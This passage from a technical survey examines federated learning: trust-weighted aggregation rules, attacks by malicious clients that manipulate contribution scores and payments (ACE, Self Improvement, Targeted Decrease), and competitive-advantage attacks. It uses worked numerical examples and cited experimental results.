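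Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against attacks optimised to defeat it by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. With 60 percent of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate on MNIST was 4 percent, the same as for federated averaging without an attack. An attack on Krum raised its error rate from 10 to 90 percent. The optimised attacks tried to move the global model in the opposite direction to normal training, so these results don't show how well FLTrust protects an individual client.

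The main objection to FLTrust is that the server needs a clean dataset, which Ebron and colleagues consider impractical in many applications. Cao and colleagues themselves found that FLTrust works only if this dataset doesn't differ too much from the clients' combined data, and their proof assumes that all honest clients draw data from the same distribution. If the server had no examples like the victim's and g_0 pointed towards (1, 0), the victim's score would be zero even without an attack. A drug consortium would have particular trouble obtaining a representative dataset for the server, since its members join to pool data that nobody else has.

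### Trust-weighted rules in 2025 and 2026

Many recent rules build on these ideas by adding a memory. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, measure each client's distance from the geometric median and convert it into a factor φ, which is 1 for nearby updates and 0 for distant ones. A client's reputation then changes each round according to

new reputation = ρ × old reputation + (1 − ρ) × φ

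and its weight is proportional to its reputation times φ. On a dataset of 5G network traffic with malicious clients, this reached 98.66 percent accuracy, compared with 96.15 percent for the next-best rule and 23.73 percent for Krum. Without the reputation part, accuracy was 84.77 percent.

Memory helps against persistent attackers but could also make bad-mouthing last longer. Under plain averaging, the victim's influence recovers as soon as the attack stops. With ρ = 0.9, if an attacker pushed a victim to φ = 0 for ten rounds, the victim would keep 35 percent of its former reputation and recover to only 77 percent after ten normal rounds. But an attacker may have difficulty producing φ = 0. In the four-client example, the geometric median is (1, 0) whether the attacker is honest or flips the victim's update, so the flip doesn't change the victim's φ.

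*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) combines trust weights with a filter. One part of the filter compares each update's direction with that of the coordinate-wise median. An update of ordinary length gets a quality score of (1 + cosine)/2, and the server rejects any update that scores below 0.55. In the four-client example, the victim's update has a cosine of 0 with the median when the attacker is honest, so it scores 0.5 and the server rejects it. If the attacker copies the victim's update, the victim's score rises to 0.85 and its update passes this test.

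Their experiment used 50 clients, a fifth of which trained on false labels. When the clients' data differed strongly, the filter rejected 88.55 percent of malicious updates but also 23.1 percent of honest ones. Accuracy with the filter was 95.25 percent, compared with 79.63 percent for federated averaging. Using trust weights without the filter let in every malicious update, yet accuracy reached 96.43 percent. Reducing the influence of suspicious clients therefore produced a model at least as accurate as excluding them did, and it kept the honest updates that the filter rejected.

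Bouchiha and Blanc compared how well several rules separate honest from malicious clients by reputation, scored from 0 to 1. The average gap between the two groups was at least 0.70 with NNM and about 0.61 with FLAME, a defence that clusters updates. With another system, AutoDFL, malicious clients that planted hidden errors kept reputations as high as 0.85 when data were dissimilar. These are group averages, so they could remain high even if one honest client had lost most of its reputation.

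Other recent rules turn trust scores into shares, so one client's score affects everyone's weight. *FLARE* multiplies each client's reputation by its sample count and divides by the total. *FedAgain* (2026), a method for identifying kidney stones in medical images, gives more weight to clients with low errors on a benchmark and models that have not diverged far. Clients send both measures to the server with their models, so a dishonest client might gain weight by reporting better figures. As with a false sample count, this would reduce every other client's share, not just the victim's.

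None of the attacks in these recent experiments appears to target one honest client's weight, which leaves Lewis and colleagues' 2023 work as the exception. Sheikhi and colleagues tested false labels, noise, sign flips, hidden errors and sybils, while Shrestha and Joshi tested only false labels. *MURIM* (2025), which uses reputations to divide rewards, considers clients that reverse their own updates or add noise to them, along with two attacks on privacy. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores updates on both closeness and dissimilarity. It assumes attackers who see every honest update, but these attackers aim to disrupt training as a whole.

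Parsa and colleagues ran the test closest to a noisy sign flip, using a method that learns the clients' weights during training. Of their 200 clients, 40 percent were malicious. Each malicious client reversed its own update, added a small random vector and reported a falsely low loss. The average malicious weight fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001. This shows that the method can suppress such submissions, but the experiment did not test whether an attacker can lower another client's weight by submitting the reverse of that client's update, since each attacker reversed only its own.

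## Attacks on the credit that clients receive

If a consortium divides money according to contribution scores, an attacker may care more about changing a competitor's score than about changing the competitor's effect on the model. The attacker's submission can raise the competitor's net effect while lowering its score, or the reverse.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Both scores start from a utility function U(S), which measures how good the model is when the server combines only the updates of the clients in group S. The leave-one-out score of client k is

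LOO_k = U(all clients) − U(all clients except k).

The Shapley value averages the same kind of difference over every group S that doesn't contain k:

Shapley_k = (1/K) Σ [U(S and k) − U(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|)

where K is the number of clients, |S| is the number of clients in S, and C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. Dividing by this number gives every group size the same total weight. With four clients, a quarter of the Shapley value comes from what client k achieves alone, a quarter from what it adds to one other client on average, a quarter from what it adds to a pair, and a quarter from what it adds to all three. The last of these is the leave-one-out score.

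Pejo and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets four fairness conditions. Under these conditions, the scores add up to the model's total utility, equal contributors get equal scores, a client that never helps gets zero, and scores for two separate measures of utility can be added together.

To avoid training a new model for every group of clients, servers usually recombine the updates they have already received in a round, measure the utility of each combination, and add up the scores over all rounds. GTG-Shapley, an approximation that Pejo and colleagues use, also skips rounds in which the model barely improves, samples only some of the orders in which clients could join, and ignores very small gains.

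The scores also depend on the choice of U, which is normally accuracy or loss on the server's test data. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored the same clients on accuracy, equal treatment of demographic groups, stability under random noise, and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. The four sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, and some clients that improved accuracy made the model worse in another respect.

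The Shapley value divides credit fairly only among the members that the server counts. Suppose two clients have identical data, and either one's data alone would produce a model worth 1. Each gets 0.5. If one of them joins under two names, the server counts three members and gives each a third, so that client gets 0.67 in total and the other gets 0.33. Pejo cites related work showing that Shapley-based rewards can encourage participants to split up their data, which makes the shared model worse.

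### Why a sign flip can raise the victim's score

The effect of a malicious update on credit is easiest to see under two simplifying assumptions. First, utility is linear, meaning that each update g_k has a utility u_k and the utility of an average of updates is the average of their utilities. Second, when the server leaves a client out, it rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, as in the earlier examples. The results below are derived from these assumptions, not from experiments.

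Let ū be the weighted mean utility of everyone except the victim. The full model has utility

p_v u_v + (1 − p_v) ū.

Without the victim, the utility is just ū. Subtracting gives the victim's leave-one-out score:

LOO_v = p_v (u_v − ū).

The attacker can't change p_v or u_v, but its own update is part of ū. It can therefore raise the victim's score by making the other clients look worse on average, or lower it by making them look better.

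Suppose the victim's update has a utility of 2 in the four-client federation and each other client's honest update has a utility of 1. If everyone is honest, the victim scores 0.3 × (2 − 1) = 0.30. If the attacker sends −g_v, that update has a utility of −2, so ū falls to 0.57 and the victim's score rises to 0.43. If the attacker instead copies the victim's update, ū rises to 1.14 and the victim's score falls to 0.26.

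| Attacker's submission | Victim's net pull | Model's utility | Victim's leave-one-out score | Victim's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own honest update | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Copy | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Plain sign flip | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| Full cancellation | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.48 |

The Shapley values assume that a model without any updates has zero utility. They move in the same direction as the leave-one-out scores.

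The result is most extreme under full cancellation, when the model learns nothing from the victim's update but the victim's leave-one-out score doubles. When the server removes the victim, nothing offsets the attacker's −3 g_v in the average, and the utility drops from 0.6 to zero. The victim therefore gets credit for all of the model's remaining utility, although its update only offset the attack.

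A copy of the victim's update lowers the victim's score because it makes the victim easier to replace. To reduce the score to zero, and so leave the victim with no credit, the attacker would have to send 4 g_v. This would raise the victim's net pull on the model to 0.7, more than double its previous value.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **Rescaling.** If the server removed the victim's term without rescaling the other weights, the victim would score p_v u_v = 0.6 whatever the attacker sent.
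- **The test data.** If the server's test data contain nothing like the victim's data, u_v may be negative. A flip then lowers the victim's score and a copy raises it.
- **Linearity.** Utility is roughly linear only for small changes to the model. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, and a step that is too long can make a model worse even if it points in a good direction.

### From scores to payments

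A higher score doesn't always bring a higher payment, because the payment also depends on everyone else's score. Leave-one-out scores can be negative, so a server has to convert them before using them to divide money. In some experiments, Pejo and colleagues subtract the lowest score from every score and divide the results by their sum to get shares that add up to one.

Applying this conversion to the leave-one-out scores in the linear example gives:

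| Attacker's submission | Victim's share | Attacker's share | Client b's share | Client c's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own honest update | 63% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| Copy | 51% | 33% | 0% | 16% |
| Plain sign flip | 53% | 0% | 23% | 23% |

The flip raises the victim's score but lowers its share. The attacker's score falls to −0.33 and becomes the lowest, so the server adds 0.33 to every client's score. This addition raises the scores of clients b and c by a larger proportion than the victim's.

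An attacker that wants money should therefore send the copy, which moves 12 percentage points of credit from the victim to the attacker. The flip leaves the attacker with nothing. The copy counts as good-mouthing if influence means net pull, and as bad-mouthing if influence means credit.

### Scores that measure agreement

Some servers avoid testing many combinations by scoring each client on how closely its update agrees with the aggregate. A client's credit then rises and falls with its net pull. In the two-parameter example used for the aggregation rules, a flip reduced the victim's cosine similarity with the average to zero, while a copy more than doubled it.

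Here too, the flip hurts the attacker, whose cosine similarity drops from 0.95 to 0, while those of clients b and c rise from 0.95 to 1.

Pejo and colleagues measured the credit that a client receives when it reverses its own update. They used adaptive weighting (ADP), which averages a client's cosine distance from the aggregate over all rounds and gives a higher score for a smaller distance. With five clients that had similar data, the client that reversed its update received a share of 0.145, while honest clients each received 0.214. Under GTG-Shapley, its share was 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.042, which was barely below the honest clients' shares of about 0.20.

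Agreement scores are therefore better at exposing a crude attacker, but they can reward the size of a client's dataset more than its quality. When one client held 51 percent of the data, ADP gave it 56 percent of the credit, while a client with 6 percent of the data got 5 percent. GTG-Shapley gave the same two clients 19 and 20 percent. A client that overstated its sample count would probably gain credit under ADP as well as weight in the average.

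### Raising one's own score

Most published attacks on contribution scores are a form of self-promotion. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest of them. The attacker has poor data and would normally get a low score. It tries to predict how the global model will change next and submits the prediction as its own update, expecting that a client whose update resembles the aggregate will seem to have contributed a lot.

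The attacker needs only the global models that every client receives. It works as follows:

1. For the first few rounds, it trains normally or sends back the last global update with a little noise, and stores the global models.
2. It then predicts the next global update as the last one plus a correction, H (w_t − w_{t−1}). Here w_t is the current global model, w_{t−1} is the previous one, and H describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. A standard algorithm estimates the correction from the last few rounds.
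3. If the correction is longer than the last change in the model, the attacker considers the prediction unreliable and does what it did in step 1.
4. Otherwise it submits the prediction. If the server scores by cosine, the attacker can lengthen the prediction so that it dominates the aggregate. If the server uses test data, the attacker can predict several steps ahead.

The attacker gets more credit while doing almost no computation. For a small image model, one prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

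Xu and colleagues tested ACE against five scoring methods:

- **FedSV** computes Shapley values in each round from the loss on the server's validation data.
- **LOO** computes leave-one-out scores from the same kind of data.
- **CFFL** measures the accuracy of each client's own model on the validation data.
- **GDR** approximates the Shapley value from the cosine between a client's update and the aggregate.
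- **RFFL** uses that cosine similarity directly. This is the reputation system mentioned earlier that sends clients with low reputations a less complete gradient.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They usually had ten clients, and the attacker was the one with the lowest honest score. On Tiny-ImageNet, with CFFL and clients that held different numbers of classes, ACE moved the attacker from last place to second, while the simpler attacks left it in last place. In other tests on CIFAR-10 with 10, 20 or 50 clients, the attacker ranked first in 14 of 18 settings.

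A rise in rank can exaggerate how much credit the attacker gains. With CFFL and ten clients that had similar data, the attacker moved from last to first, but its share of the total score rose only from 0.099 to 0.105. With RFFL and clients that had different amounts of data, its share rose much more, from 0.045 to 0.196. The other nine clients' combined share fell from 0.955 to 0.804, so they lost 16 percent of their credit on average, though the attacker can't choose which of them loses most.

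The linear derivation suggests why the scoring method matters. A client that submits exactly the average of the other clients' updates gets the highest possible cosine score, but its leave-one-out score is zero because removing it changes nothing. A score of zero helps only a client whose honest score would be negative.

ACE never lowered the model's accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points, and often raised it, because the attacker's prediction was more useful than an update from its poor data. On MNIST with unevenly distributed classes, accuracy under CFFL rose from 79.4 to 83.2 percent.

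Xu and colleagues also tested whether six methods could identify the attacker, and told the server how many malicious clients to look for. Five were adapted from existing defences: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FABA (which flags the update furthest from the mean) and Sniper (which looks for the largest group of mutually similar updates). The sixth picked a client at random and was right 10 percent of the time. The other five were right at most 2.2 percent of the time, and FoolsGold never found the attacker. Defences that look for outliers do worse than chance here because the attacker's update is close to the average, while honest clients with unusual data send updates that are further from it.

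### Training on the test

Pejo and colleagues studied a more direct attack called Self Improvement. In each round, attacker a chooses its submission w_a to solve

maximise score(a) over w_a.

A lower loss on the server's test data raises the score, so the attacker can train on those data. To do this, it must have a copy of the test set and know the scoring method. Pejo and colleagues argue that clients usually know which benchmark the server uses. The attacker in their experiments also sees the honest clients' updates before it submits its own. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the attacker might host the server itself, in a system where the other members can check how the scores are calculated but can't check the training.

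The experiments used five clients, plain federated averaging, and two methods of scoring clients, leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley. Self Improvement was tested only on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, because the attack needed the full test set and ran out of memory on images.

In the third round, with similar data, the attacker's leave-one-out score rose by 214 percent and its GTG-Shapley score by 103 percent. The leave-one-out percentage overstates the change, because the score started close to zero and rose by only 0.0008. With dissimilar data, the scores rose by 210 and 58 percent. The increases were statistically significant in all but one of the settings tested.

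Self Improvement also lowers the global model's loss, so Pejo and colleagues question whether it is malicious and conclude that the attacker deserves the higher score under the agreed measure. This conclusion holds only if the test data remain a fair test. An update fitted to the test data may improve the model more on those data than on new data, and the consortium would then reward the attacker for the difference.

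### Filling gaps with synthetic data

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a few synthetic images to its real training data. It gives them labels that are rare or missing in its own data, because utility-based scores reward a client for covering classes that other clients lack.

A pre-trained image generator turns a list of numbers, z, into a batch of images. In each round, the attacker adjusts z to reduce the sum of three terms:

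- one minus the cosine between the gradient on the synthetic images and a reference direction, such as the last change in the global model;
- the difference in length between that gradient and the reference;
- the global model's ordinary training loss on the synthetic images.

The attacker then trains on the real and synthetic images together and submits the resulting update. Unlike ACE, this attack involves real training, and the update should help the model.

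The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker needs to know. In the threat model, the attacker sees only the global models, but the full algorithm, as described, takes the reference direction from the median of the honest clients' updates, which an ordinary client wouldn't have.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, three image datasets and three neural networks, using FedSV to score clients. The attacker ranked last in all nine combinations of dataset and network when it behaved honestly, and between second and seventh when it attacked. It reached the top five in only three of the nine cases, although they describe the attack as moving it into the upper half of the ranking.

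The attacker's best result in the nine cases was on CIFAR-10 with one of the three networks, where it ranked second and its share rose from 0.055 to 0.168, its highest. In the illustrated example, most honest clients lost credit, while a few kept their share or gained slightly. The shares come from subtracting the lowest score, as described above, so an attacker whose share was zero before the attack had only scored lowest and may still have helped the model.

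Matching the direction and length of a reference gradient without using synthetic images was less effective than the full attack. In one comparison, it moved the last-placed client to seventh, while the full attack moved it to fourth. The synthetic images therefore seem to do more than bring the client into agreement with the others.

Compared with training without an attack, accuracy ranged from 4.4 points lower to 7.1 points higher, a wider range than the paper's description of a narrow margin suggests. A defence that removes updates far from the rest again did worse than random guessing at finding the attacker, with a precision of at most 2 percent.

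### Lowering a competitor's score

Targeted Decrease, the second attack by Pejo and colleagues, is the closest published equivalent of bad-mouthing a client's credit. The attacker solves

minimise score(v) + γ ‖w_a‖² over w_a

subject to (loss with the attacker − loss without the attacker)² < ε.

The second term discourages very large submissions, and the constraint is meant to stop the global model from getting noticeably worse. The experiments used γ = 0.001 and ε = 0.005.

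When the loss is curved, an attacker can lower the victim's score by pushing the model so far that the victim's update makes it overshoot. The linear derivation leaves out curvature, so it suggests that the attacker can lower the score only by submitting something more useful. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the loss on the test data is half the squared distance between the parameter and 1.5. The victim's update would move the parameter by 2, and each of the others' honest updates would move it by 1. The usual weights apply.

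| | Attacker honest | Attacker sends 3 times the victim's update |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter with the victim | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Parameter without the victim | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Loss with the victim | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Loss without the victim | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| Victim's leave-one-out score | 0.105 | −0.022 |

Even without the victim's update, the attack pushes the model past its optimum, and the victim's update then moves it further away. The victim therefore appears harmful, although its net pull has doubled to 0.6. The attacker's score also falls, from −0.006 to −0.031, because the model would be better without the attacker's update. In a neural network, the optimiser can search thousands of directions for a similar effect.

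Pejo and colleagues tested the attack on Adult and Fashion-MNIST, again with five clients. It needed 1 to 3 percent of the test set, much less than Self Improvement needed, but the attacker still had to see the honest clients' updates.

The attack was more effective when clients had dissimilar data. On the Adult dataset, it changed the victim's leave-one-out score in the third round by an average of 0.0014 with similar data and 0.0275 with dissimilar data. All of the changes with dissimilar data were statistically significant on both datasets, but most of those with similar data were not. Pejo and colleagues explain that when clients resemble each other, it is hard to craft an update that harms only one.

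As with ratings and net pull, harming a client was easier than helping one. On Adult with dissimilar data, Self Improvement changed the attacker's own leave-one-out score by only 0.0016 in the third round. Targeted Decrease changed the victim's score 17 times as much.

However, the attacker always lost more of its own score than the victim did. A company that wants a larger payment would have no reason to attack alone. Under GTG-Shapley, the other honest clients' scores often rose, so an accomplice among them might benefit.

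The attack was also easy to notice over time. The constraint limits the damage in a single round, but the global model's loss grew without limit when the attacker repeated the attack over many rounds. Pejo and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance would be enough to detect it. They expect later versions to be harder to spot, and say future work should try to drop the assumptions that the attacker has a copy of the test data and can access the honest updates.

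### Credit under Krum and Zeno

Robust aggregation rules also change clients' scores, so a server that uses one may not be better protected. Pejo and colleagues compared plain averaging with Krum, which selects a single update, and Zeno, which keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on trusted data. One of the five clients in their comparison trained on false labels.

| Aggregation rule | False-label client's ADP share | False-label client's GTG-Shapley share |
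|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.188 | 0.192 |
| Krum | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| Zeno | 0.172 | 0.210 |

ADP gave the malicious client the lowest score under every rule. GTG-Shapley gave it slightly more credit under Krum and Zeno than under plain averaging, and under Zeno the malicious client had the highest score of all five. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the robust rules had suppressed the bad update so well that it no longer appeared harmful. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs (about 0.04), so it is safer to conclude that GTG-Shapley failed to identify the malicious client under any rule.

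Krum had a clearer effect in a test without a deliberate attacker. The proportion of random labels rose across the five clients, from zero for the first to 100% for the fifth. Under plain averaging, ADP ranked them correctly, from 0.215 for the cleanest data to 0.173 for the noisiest. Under Krum, the client with clean data got the lowest share, 0.188, so a consortium that used ADP with Krum to set payments would have paid it less than the client with completely random labels, which got 0.212.

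Pejo and colleagues did not test Self Improvement or Targeted Decrease under Krum or Zeno. They kept the two parts of their study separate, partly because ACE had already shown that subtle attacks on credit can escape defences designed for obviously harmful updates.

Krum may make credit easier to transfer. If the server also applied Krum when computing leave-one-out scores, most clients would score zero, because removing a client that Krum did not select usually leaves the model unchanged. If an attacker then changed Krum's choice by copying a rival's update, it could move all the credit from one client to another.

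### When the attacker wants a better model than its competitors

Some attackers may care less about payment than about having a better model than the other clients. In *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025), malicious clients damage the global model but keep a private one that combines their own training with what they learn from the global updates. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and 40 percent of clients malicious, one attack left honest clients with 41.4 percent accuracy and the attackers with 52.2 percent. All clients would have had 61.3 percent if everyone had been honest. The attackers therefore had to accept a worse model to gain an advantage, which might still benefit a bank that competes on fraud detection.

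Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied the same motive in systems without a central server. Their SelfishAttack is designed to make honest clients' models worse while keeping them good enough for the attackers to learn from. With 6 selfish clients out of 20 on CIFAR-10, the selfish clients' models were more accurate than the others' by 15.0 percentage points under averaging, 11.9 under the median and 11.3 under the trimmed mean. Under the trimmed mean, the selfish clients reached 59.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent if they had trained only with each other and 64.4 percent if everyone had been honest. Under averaging they reached only 47.5 percent, so they would have done better training only with each other. A selfish client can send a different model to each recipient, so it could single out one competitor,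 but Jia and colleagues attacked all 14 honest clients.
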